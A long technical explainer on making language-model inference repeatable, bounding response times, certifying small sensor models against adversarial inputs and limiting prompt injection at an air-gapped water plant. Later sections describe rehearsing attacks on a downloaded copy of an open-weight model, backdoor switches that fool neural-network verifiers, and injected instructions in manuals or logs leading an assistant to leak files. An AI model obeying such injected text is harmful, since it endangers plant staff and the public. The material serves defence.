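A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches will give the same answers. Many engineers blame random timing when answers differ, because cores finish in an unpredictable order and the machine may add their results as they arrive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe this order as "determined by thread scheduling". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows why this explanation is mostly wrong. Some kernels do add results in order of arrival, but the ones that produce a language model's answers normally avoid it. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gave results that were identical to the last bit.

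A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it processes prompts one at a time. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) observed this in *BlockLock* on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and traced it to the default attention kernel. Disabling that kernel made the answers identical. Engineers should therefore check that a model gives the same answer each time to a prompt run alone before they look for effects of batching.

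### How often answers change

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. The next token began Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. Once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing different texts, which usually diverge further. After the lab changed the kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

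Both birthplaces are correct, and most differences are just as harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. With a larger model, the final answer changed on 16. Differences matter more when a program acts on the output. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and two requests produced a different call when the batch changed.

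### Fixing three operations

To make a model batch-invariant, engineers have to fix the order of addition in every operation that adds numbers. There are three such operations on a single accelerator.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the sum of their squares. The usual kernel gives each token to one core, which always adds the squares in the same order. The order changes only when there are fewer tokens than cores and the kernel splits a token's sum to keep the spare cores busy. Never splitting the sum keeps the order fixed. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those batches finish quickly anyway.

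Matrix multiplication consists of many sums of products. Kernels divide the output into tiles and give each tile to a core, but with a small batch they may also split the individual sums, or use a different chip instruction that adds in another order. Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition the same by using one kernel configuration for every batch size, and lost about 20% of the speed. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss with the lab's kernels, from 527 to 194 trillion operations a second, for one multiplication in an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss depends heavily on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

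Attention is the hardest operation to fix because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and may already hold part of it in the attention cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it adds the contributions in a different order. The fix is to write the new tokens into the cache first and then process all 128 the same way.

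Attention kernels must also split long conversations among cores, or they would be very slow. The usual method chooses the number of pieces based on the load. It might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 when the load is light and two of 500 when it is heavy. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load.

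The laboratory measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model on one accelerator. This took 26 seconds with the default kernels and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved attention kernel cut the repeatable version's time to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default.

### Different machines and extra digits

Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable on one kind of machine. Yuan and colleagues tested how much answers change when the machine varies as well as the batch size. They ran four models at temperature 0 in all 12 combinations of two accelerator types, two accelerator counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

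That is the most extreme result. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer counts for 3.3 points. The same model varied by about 1 point on a set of 500 problems, and models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the competition. Even so, an engineer who compares two models on different machines could easily mistake this variation for a difference in quality.

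Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than running the whole model in 32 bits, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations. The order of addition can still vary, but the rounding errors are so small that they seldom change which token has the highest score.

Extra numerical precision makes changed answers rarer, but no amount of it prevents them all. If each token has probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.2% and 500 tokens, that is 63%. If extra digits make the errors 1,000 times smaller, p falls to about 0.0002% and the probability of a changed answer falls to 0.1%. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6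 million tokens and found gaps between candidate tokens' scores down to the smallest size they could measure. Ten times more precision therefore gives about ten times fewer changed tokens.

Cooper and colleagues combined 32-bit calculation with a fixed order of addition in the matrix multiplications. With default settings, between 31% and 100% of test problems had given different answers on at least two of three NVIDIA accelerator types. Their method left only one difference, a single token in one problem, which came from an attention kernel they had not changed. The plant can avoid most of this work by using one type of accelerator, including for spares. If a failure forces it to run the model on four accelerators instead of eight, it should expect different answers and keep a separate set of reference answers for that configuration.

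### Repeatable modes in vLLM and SGLang

Operators of open-weight models often use vLLM or SGLang, two free inference programs. Both now have a repeatable mode based on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. It runs on NVIDIA accelerators from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel models, and it switches off several optimisations. The tested models include gpt-oss-120b and the Llama 3.1 series, but not newer ones such as GLM-5.3. When a model runs on several accelerators, the mode does not yet support certain data sizes, but none of the tested models use them. Support has grown quickly. According to an earlier edition of the page, the mode required an H100 or newer, so a plant that froze its software then would have fewer chips to choose from.

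SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention kernels that work with its repeatable mode. One of the most common, FlashInfer, cannot reuse cached text from earlier requests in this mode, which matters if every question starts with the same long instructions. SGLang also supports repeatable answers above temperature 0 by using a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. The seed is 42 unless the user picks another.

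Reported slowdowns from deterministic inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, reported an average slowdown of 34%. Later tests by Qi and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns.

| Test | Model and load | Time in repeatable mode (default = 1) |
|---|---|---|
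| Thinking Machines Lab | 8 billion parameters, one accelerator, short answers | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | 8 billion parameters, one accelerator, 256 requests | 1.3 on average in SGLang |
| Qi and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion parameters, four requests at a time | 2.2 to 2.5 in vLLM |
| Xin and colleagues | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four accelerators, several loads | 1.6 to 6.3 in SGLang, 2.8 to 10.3 in vLLM |

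The largest slowdowns in Xin and colleagues' tests occurred on overloaded servers, where the queue kept growing because requests arrived faster than the repeatable mode could process them. A plant with ten operators would rarely have that problem. It should still measure the slowdown on its own machine, because the table shows that results from one setup are a poor guide to another.

Researchers have found faster methods. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the answers change because the server picks different kernels for different batches. They fixed the values that determine this choice, which kept the time between 1.04 and 1.17 times the default. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch, so that a protected request always occupies the same space whatever runs beside it. This added 5% to 7% to the time in vLLM. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads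 batches to a constant size. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. Only requests that need repeatability take the extra time.

All of these are research prototypes, so an isolated plant that adopted one might have to maintain it alone. A better long-term prospect is for developers to build batch invariance into their models' own software, as DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference with minimal loss of speed.

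The plant may not need any of this if it can process one request at a time, which keeps the batch size at one. The engineers would still have to turn off the reuse of cached text or test that it does not affect the answers. Processing requests singly wastes most of the accelerator's capacity, which makes it impractical for busy services, but the waste may not matter for a few operators who ask several questions an hour.

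### Setting up and testing repeatability

1. Pin everything that can affect the calculation. This includes the weights, the number of bits per weight, the inference program and its settings, the driver, and the type and number of accelerators.
2. Pin the whole prompt. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the model receives a different input each day. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this alone raised the share of differing results by up to 37.6 percentage points, and it looked like a hardware fault.
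3. Turn on the repeatable mode and set the temperature to 0, or fix the seed. All requests should use the same sampling method. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed when another request in the batch used a different one.
4. Send the same prompt alone many times. If the results differ, change the attention kernel before going further.
5. Vary the batch. LMSYS used three tests for this: the same prompt in batches of different sizes, short and long prompts mixed together, and prompts that share beginnings of different lengths. In 50 trials with default settings, one prompt gave 18 different outputs. In repeatable mode, every prompt gave one.
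6. Compare the results bit by bit, including the probabilities of the tokens as well as the text. A changed probability reveals a problem even if the model happens to choose the same words.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after any change to the items in steps 1 to 3.

If a fault changes the text in 1% of batches, 50 trials will miss it 61% of the time, and engineers need about 300 trials to reduce that to 5%. Comparing probabilities makes the test more sensitive, because rounding differences change them far more often than they change the text.

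Engineers should run these tests even if a program has a repeatable mode. Yang, In and Zhang (*Batch-invariance*, December 2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode on several small models, and the output of every model still varied. Bao, Wang and Chen (*God Does Not Play Dice*, 2026) studied AI agents that write kernels and found 19 confirmed violations of batch invariance among 83 published artefacts. Quantisation can cause the same fault. Some 8-bit methods calculate one scaling factor for the whole batch, so one user's text affects how the machine rounds another's. The plant should choose a method with fixed scaling factors or a separate factor for each token.

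The sensor model is easier to make repeatable because it can process one reading at a time on an ordinary processor with a fixed order of addition. If it takes a vote among noisy copies, it also needs a fixed random seed. Once both models are repeatable, the plant can re-run logged requests as an audit.

### Keeping the response time within a limit

A repeatable answer can still arrive too late. For a language model, the response time is roughly

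T = W + P/p + N/g

where W is the wait before processing starts, P is the number of tokens in the prompt, p is the number it processes per second, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and g is the number it generates per second.

Engineers can limit P and N directly, and vLLM and SGLang let them set a maximum answer length. Suppose the plant needs an answer within 30 seconds. The plant allows prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, which the machine processes at 2,000 a second, and answers of up to 400 tokens, which it generates at 20 a second. The longest permitted request then takes 4 + 20 = 24 seconds if it starts at once. If the repeatable mode makes generation 1.6 times slower, that request takes 36 seconds and misses the deadline. Reducing the answer limit to 300 tokens shortens it to 28 seconds.

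An output limit matters most for models that reason at length before answering. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the length of one model's answers to the same competition problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between configurations, or seven and a half minutes at 20 tokens a second. The limit can cut off the last step of a procedure, so when an answer reaches it, the program should mark the answer as incomplete and show the manual page.

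The wait W depends on other users, so the plant has to reserve capacity. If the machine handles one request at a time and ten people ask at once, the last may wait 9 × 24 = 216 seconds before processing starts. The plant could give the control room its own accelerators, or limit how many requests everyone else can send. Putting urgent questions at the front of the queue helps less, because they still wait for the request in progress unless the program can interrupt it.

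Sharing a batch shortens the queue, but one user's request can slow down the others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second in total. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to its slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. Each user's share dropped from about 85 tokens a second to 38, so a 300-token answer would take 8 seconds instead of 3.5. Engineers should measure response times with the repeatable mode on, even if only a few requests use it.

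Averages are little help in setting a deadline. Even if 99% of answers arrive within 10 seconds, the rest could take a minute. The plant should test the longest permitted prompts and answers with the maximum number of users, and include a cold start with an empty cache. The test traffic should also resemble real traffic. When Xin and colleagues applied settings they had tuned for short chats to long documents, the typical wait for the first token rose from 0.24 seconds to 4.75 seconds.

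Measuring response times cannot prove that no slower case exists. If 1,000 test requests all meet the deadline, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests will miss it, but an attacker will look for requests unlike those in the test. A firm limit on response time needs a separate timer. If no complete answer has arrived after 30 seconds, the timer stops the request and the operator's screen shows the relevant manual page.

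### Repeatable mistakes and rehearsed attacks

Making a model repeatable does not make it more accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the smaller model solved 93.6% of the mathematics problems in SGLang's repeatable mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% with default settings. If a model sometimes gives the right restart procedure and sometimes the wrong one, making it repeatable means that the exact same prompt always gets the same procedure, which may be wrong.

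A system that gives the same output for the same input may still answer similar questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four versions correctly on each of four tries.

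The difference is large because occasional failures add up. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be right. A model that was right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four right answers is 5 in 15, or 33%. A repeatable model would score 0% or 100% on that question, though it could still fail one of the variants.

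The test exaggerates how unreliable these models are in ordinary work, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Vision problems caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures are also less relevant to a model that only reads text. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. The method is still useful to the plant. An operator may ask "How do I restart P-204 after a power cut?" or "Power's back, P-204 won't start, what now?", and the model could consistently get one right and the other wrong. The engineers should therefore write several versions of each important test question and count it as passed only if the model answers all of them correctly.

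Repeatability can help an attacker too. If the plant runs an open-weight model, anyone can download the same weights and software and buy the same type of accelerator. An attacker who also knows the plant's instructions to the model can try thousands of inputs on this copy, and any that works on the copy will work at the plant every time. If the sensor model uses a fixed seed for its noise, an attacker who learns the seed can calculate the result of the vote in advance.

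Letting the output vary would be a poor defence. Rounding differences change an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, so a strong attack would usually work anyway, and an attacker whose first attempt failed could try again. Repeatability helps defenders, who can reproduce a successful attack exactly and check whether a change stops it. But that protects the plant only against the input they tested, and an attacker can look for another.

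## Bounding how small models respond to manipulated inputs

A repeatable sensor model always gives the same answer for the same readings, but an attacker can change the readings. For a model as small as the plant's 50,000-parameter detector, engineers can sometimes prove that no change below a stated size will alter the answer. The same methods work for some image classifiers and some controllers that steer machines.

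### Adversarial inputs and the worst case

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation limit, ε, is the size of the largest alteration that engineers want the model to withstand. A classifier f is robust at input x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every alteration δ no larger than ε.

Engineers must choose how to measure the size of δ. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single reading in the input, so a limit of 0.4 lets the attacker move every reading by up to 0.4. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit lets the attacker change one reading a lot or many readings a little.

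Average accuracy doesn't measure worst-case behavior, because it is calculated on inputs that nobody designed to cause errors. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 100 readings by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If every reading has a random error of 0.1 up or down, the errors mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each error so that they all move the total the same way, by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. An archive of ordinary readings will almost never contain such a combination of errors.

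Traffic-sign models can classify ordinary images accurately and still be easy to fool with manipulated ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual contest between programs that check neural networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the contest's networks recognise traffic signs, and two of those classify more than 95% of German test images correctly. The contest included 45 checks of whether altering each pixel by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels could change a network's answer. The winning program found a successful alteration in 36 cases, 34 of them in under six seconds. No program proved any of the other nine safe.

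### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. For each training example, a program calculates which small change would increase the model's error fastest, makes that change, trims the total alteration back to the limit ε, and repeats. This search is called projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts the weights θ so that the model handles the altered example correctly. In symbols, it looks for

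min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where y is the correct answer and the loss measures the model's error.

The search only approximates the inner maximum, so training may never include the alteration that defeats the finished model. Engineers can attack the model after training and count how often it fails, but the count depends on how good their attack is. One set of 60 checks in the contest contains flaws that its designers made hard to find with projected gradient descent. A deliberately simple entrant that used this method found none, while the winner found 45.

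Another set tests two small classifiers that screen sentences sent to chatbots. Their developers had used adversarial training on regions that each enclose a sentence and its rewordings. The two best programs proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of 1,080 such regions, and found a violation in the other 662. These figures show that a model can still fail inside the regions used in its adversarial training. They don't show how much that training helped, because there is no comparison to ordinary training. Some violations may also lie at points that match no real sentence.

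### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for the vote among noisy copies described earlier. The program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, no alteration with an L2 size below

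R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

The formula works because altering the input shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of size d reduces the answer's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At d = 1, this is Φ(0.326), or 63%, so the answer is still the most likely. At d = 1.16, it falls to 50%, and another answer could be equally likely.

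Engineers cannot calculate p exactly for most networks, so they estimate it by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for 688 noisy copies out of 688, they can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. This guarantee is statistical, and the number of copies needed grows quickly with distance. Certifying R = 2 with the same noise would take about 218,000 copies, all with the same answer.

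How much change an L2 distance of 1.16 allows depends on the input. A photograph of a common size has 150,528 colour values, which engineers often scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. A sticker that changes only 100 values by 0.5 each has an L2 distance of 5, far outside the guarantee.

Suppose the water plant's detector reads 25 recent values from each of its four sensors, and one unit of input stands for 0.2 milligrams per litre of chlorine. An attacker who changes one chlorine value must move it by more than 0.23 milligrams per litre to leave the certified region. If the attacker changes all 25 equally, the guarantee covers changes of only 0.047 milligrams per litre each. The earlier attack lowered every chlorine reading by 0.4 milligrams per litre, a total change of 2 × √25 = 10 units. Certifying against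 it at p = 0.99 would require noise of 4.3 units, or 0.86 milligrams per litre, on each reading. The detector could still detect a long overdose, since noise averages out over 25 values, but it would probably miss a short one.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction gives every sensor the same limit. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify regions of other shapes, which would suit a plant whose chlorine line is easier for an attacker to reach than its flow meter. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so it can hold for a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates an attack by the size of the region around the altered input in which smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

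### How formal verification checks a whole region

Formal verification can prove a claim about every input in a region without testing each one. Many small networks consist of weighted sums followed by ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Let x be the difference between the chlorine level and its normal value. A tiny network has two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and an alarm score y = h₁ + h₂. The engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

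1. The program calculates a range for each unit. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is too high to prove the claim. The estimate is loose because it lets both units reach 1 together, which no value of x can do.
2. The program splits the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0 and y is again at most 1. The claim holds in both halves and therefore everywhere in the region.
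3. In a larger network, some parts may remain unproved after the first split. The program keeps splitting them until it proves the claim, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a useful program has to rule out most of them without examining them.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

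The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

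Each network has about 13,000 parameters, with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests don't cover the inputs between the sampled points.

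Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties with a verification program of the same name. The main results were as follows.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
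| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
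| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the 1 network tested |

The two properties were refuted for different reasons. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the engineers' requirement was too strict to allow this. The failure of the last property revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. A verification program can determine whether a network meets a written requirement, but people still have to judge whether the requirement is right.

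Katz and colleagues also tested how far an attacker would have to move five sample inputs to change the advice. Near one input, the advice could not change within a distance of 0.025 but could within 0.05. Near another, it could not change within 0.1. A proof about the area around one input therefore gives no assurance about another, and properties that cover a whole range of situations are more useful to an operator. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes using such regional proofs to help verify a complete system.

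These proofs were slow, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property, counting only the networks the program could decide, and 50 hours for a single network on another property. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues gave each program 116 seconds per check. Three programs decided all 186 ACAS Xu checks, mostly in seconds. They proved the property in 139 checks and found it violated in 47. The contest used graphics processors, but most of the improvement over nine years probably comes from better methods.

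### What programs could verify in 2026

The contest's winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, obtained these results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace sensor models | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
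| Residual image networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The program proved all 18 properties of the largest network, taking between 9 seconds and 18 minutes. It could do so because many of the checks, which ranged from altering one pixel to altering all of them, left most of the image unchanged. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of the size, but the program left 77 of their checks undecided after 100 seconds each. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the designers had removed the easiest cases. Language models are also transformers, and one with 70 billion parameters is nearly a million times larger than these vision transformers.

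The Collins Aerospace models, which estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings, are the closest match to the plant's detector. The checks covered how the output responds when 2 to 16 inputs are altered by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction as readings change, and whether it stays in an expected range for given readings. Seven programs each decided all 62 checks, so a plant could compare several independent results.

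Verification programs have bugs too, so it is worth comparing them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and gave none. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks in little more than a second each, but no other program could confirm them all, and it gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. An engineer can check a claimed violation by running the model on the counterexample, but a claimed proof is harder to check, so a second program should repeat it.

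When a network controls a machine, engineers have to verify the two together. In one set of 80 checks of whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, the two best programs proved 68 and refuted 12. The simulation uses another small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply only to the simulated drone. Someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

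### Lower accuracy and different arithmetic

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a program can prove robustness. It is never higher than ordinary accuracy and is often much lower. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image networks trained specifically for certification.

| Images and perturbation limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
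|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for the larger limit lowered ordinary accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images by 26 points. Smoothing has a similar drawback. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 distance of 0.5. Some of the gap comes from the limits of the verification programs. For a wider version of the first network, 14% of the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds, and those inputs count as uncertified even if the network is robust there.

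A proof about a network may also fail to hold for the code that runs it. Most verification programs treat the network as exact mathematics, but its output on the plant's computer also depends on rounding and the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the order or precision of the additions, so the networks behaved well as exact mathematics but badly on the targeted machine. Every verification program they tested was vulnerable.

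An attacker must tamper with the network to insert such a switch, so the danger is greatest for models obtained from outside. A plant that trains its own detector mainly has to handle ordinary rounding error. Its engineers can fix the order of additions and prove each property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and lets engineers bound the rounding error.

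### Attacks on real sensors

Mathematical limits on changes to pixels or readings leave out much of what an attacker can do, such as putting tape on a sign, shining a light into a camera or heating a temperature probe. None of these attacks has a natural value of ε, the largest change the limit allows, so engineers have to test them physically.

*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the US military's advanced research agency DARPA, says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data completely. DARPA started a programme called SABER to attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to AFCEA, a professional association for military electronics, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises. The exercises are meant to set baseline measurements for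 both attackers and defenders. Officials also plan repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles to make the attacking team more effective.

The vehicles are difficult targets because they have several kinds of sensor, and the attacking team has to consider effects on more than one. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) mentions a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and an aircraft with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA also varies how much the team knows about the system, which should show how much secrecy protects the system.

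DARPA appears to have published no SABER results by early December 2026, so there are no SABER figures yet for how often laboratory attacks succeed against moving vehicles. The work is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

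Field results will be measurements from small samples, so they will bound an attack's success rate only loosely. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, engineers can be 95% confident only that it succeeds less than about 14% of the time under the same conditions. This bound doesn't apply to other attacks, which could succeed much more often.

### What the water plant can prove

The plant's engineers can write their requirements as ranges of readings and use a verification program to try to prove that the model meets them. They assume an attacker can shift each chlorine reading by up to 0.4 milligrams per litre.

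- If every chlorine reading is at least 3.6, the detector raises a flag, whatever the other sensors show. A true level of 4.0 or more always produces such readings, even under attack.
- If every chlorine reading is between 1.2 and 2.8 and the other sensors are in their normal ranges, the detector raises no flag. An attacker therefore can't cause a false alarm while the true level is between 1.6 and 2.4.
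- Raising a chlorine reading never turns an existing flag off.

The results for the Collins Aerospace models suggest that a detector of this size can be verified, but a proof covering wide ranges for 100 inputs may still exceed the time limit. If the first proof fails, the plant can add a simple rule that flags any reading of 3.6 or more, and raise the alarm when either the rule or the model flags a problem. The model is then needed mainly for patterns that no simple rule captures, such as unusual vibration. The engineers have to repeat every proof after retraining the model.

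All three properties depend on the assumption that an attacker can shift the detector's input by at most 0.4. Proofs about the network can't enforce that limit, but redundant sensors can. Suppose the plant installs three chlorine analysers with separate wiring, each accurate to within 0.1, and passes the middle reading to the detector. If the true level is 4.3, two analysers might show 4.2 and 4.4. An attacker who controls the third can make it show 0 or 10, but the middle reading stays between 4.2 and 4.4. However far the attacker shifts one analyser's reading, the detector's input stays within 0.1 of the true level, well inside the proved range.

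An attacker who controls two analysers can choose the middle reading, and the proofs no longer help. Physical plausibility checks make this harder to hide. In the earlier example, chlorine could rise by at most 0.01 per second, or 0.3 between samples 30 seconds apart, so a jump of 1.0 means a faulty or falsified reading. The attacker has to change the readings slowly and keep them consistent with the dose calculated from pump speed and water flow.

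Replayed readings pass a check for sudden jumps because they were once real. To catch them, the plant can change the pump speed slightly at random times and confirm that the chlorine level follows after the expected delay. An earlier recording will not show the response to that change. An attacker who can see the pump command and calculate a matching response could still defeat this test, so staff should also measure the chlorine by hand once a shift, using a portable kit that is not connected to the plant's wiring.

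## Limiting what hostile text can make a language model do

Engineers can prove limits on how the plant's sensor model behaves because it takes in 100 numbers and either raises a flag or doesn't, but nobody can do the same for the language model that answers operators' questions. Engineers therefore have to assume that hostile text will sometimes change the language model's output, and limit what that output can do.

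### Why no comparable proof exists

Verifying the plant's language model would be difficult partly because of its size. The best verification program of 2026 left many checks undecided on transformers with about 70,000 parameters, and the plant's model might have 70 billion. Engineers would also have to state what the program should prove, so a faster program would not be enough.

For the sensor model, the engineers assumed that an attacker could shift each chlorine reading by at most 0.4 milligrams per litre. Text has no such natural limit. Someone who can edit a manual can add a whole page, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible insertions of 100 tokens. Limiting the number of changed words would help little, since replacing "open" with "close" changes one word and reverses the instruction. They would also need a formula for an acceptable answer, and no formula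 separates a safe restart procedure from a dangerous one.

A language model receives the operator's question and the retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the question more authority, which makes a model less likely to obey instructions in the documents but does not prevent it. Teaching a model to distinguish the two is especially hard at a water plant, because manuals consist largely of instructions that the operator wants to read, such as "Close valve V-12 before restarting the pump." A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be useless there.

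The gap extends beyond water treatment. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by calling software functions known as tools. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. They found that all four fields lacked safety guarantees that hold under attack.

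### What an air gap stops

An air gap blocks network traffic, but staff often carry text across it, including suppliers' manuals and contractors' emails. Logs contain whatever people typed into a machine, and someone outside the plant may have written a sensor's label. Any of this text can contain an instruction that the model follows.

An air gap stops a prompt injection from making the assistant send confidential files directly to an outside address. The files can leave only if a person carries them out, perhaps in a monthly report that the assistant helped write.

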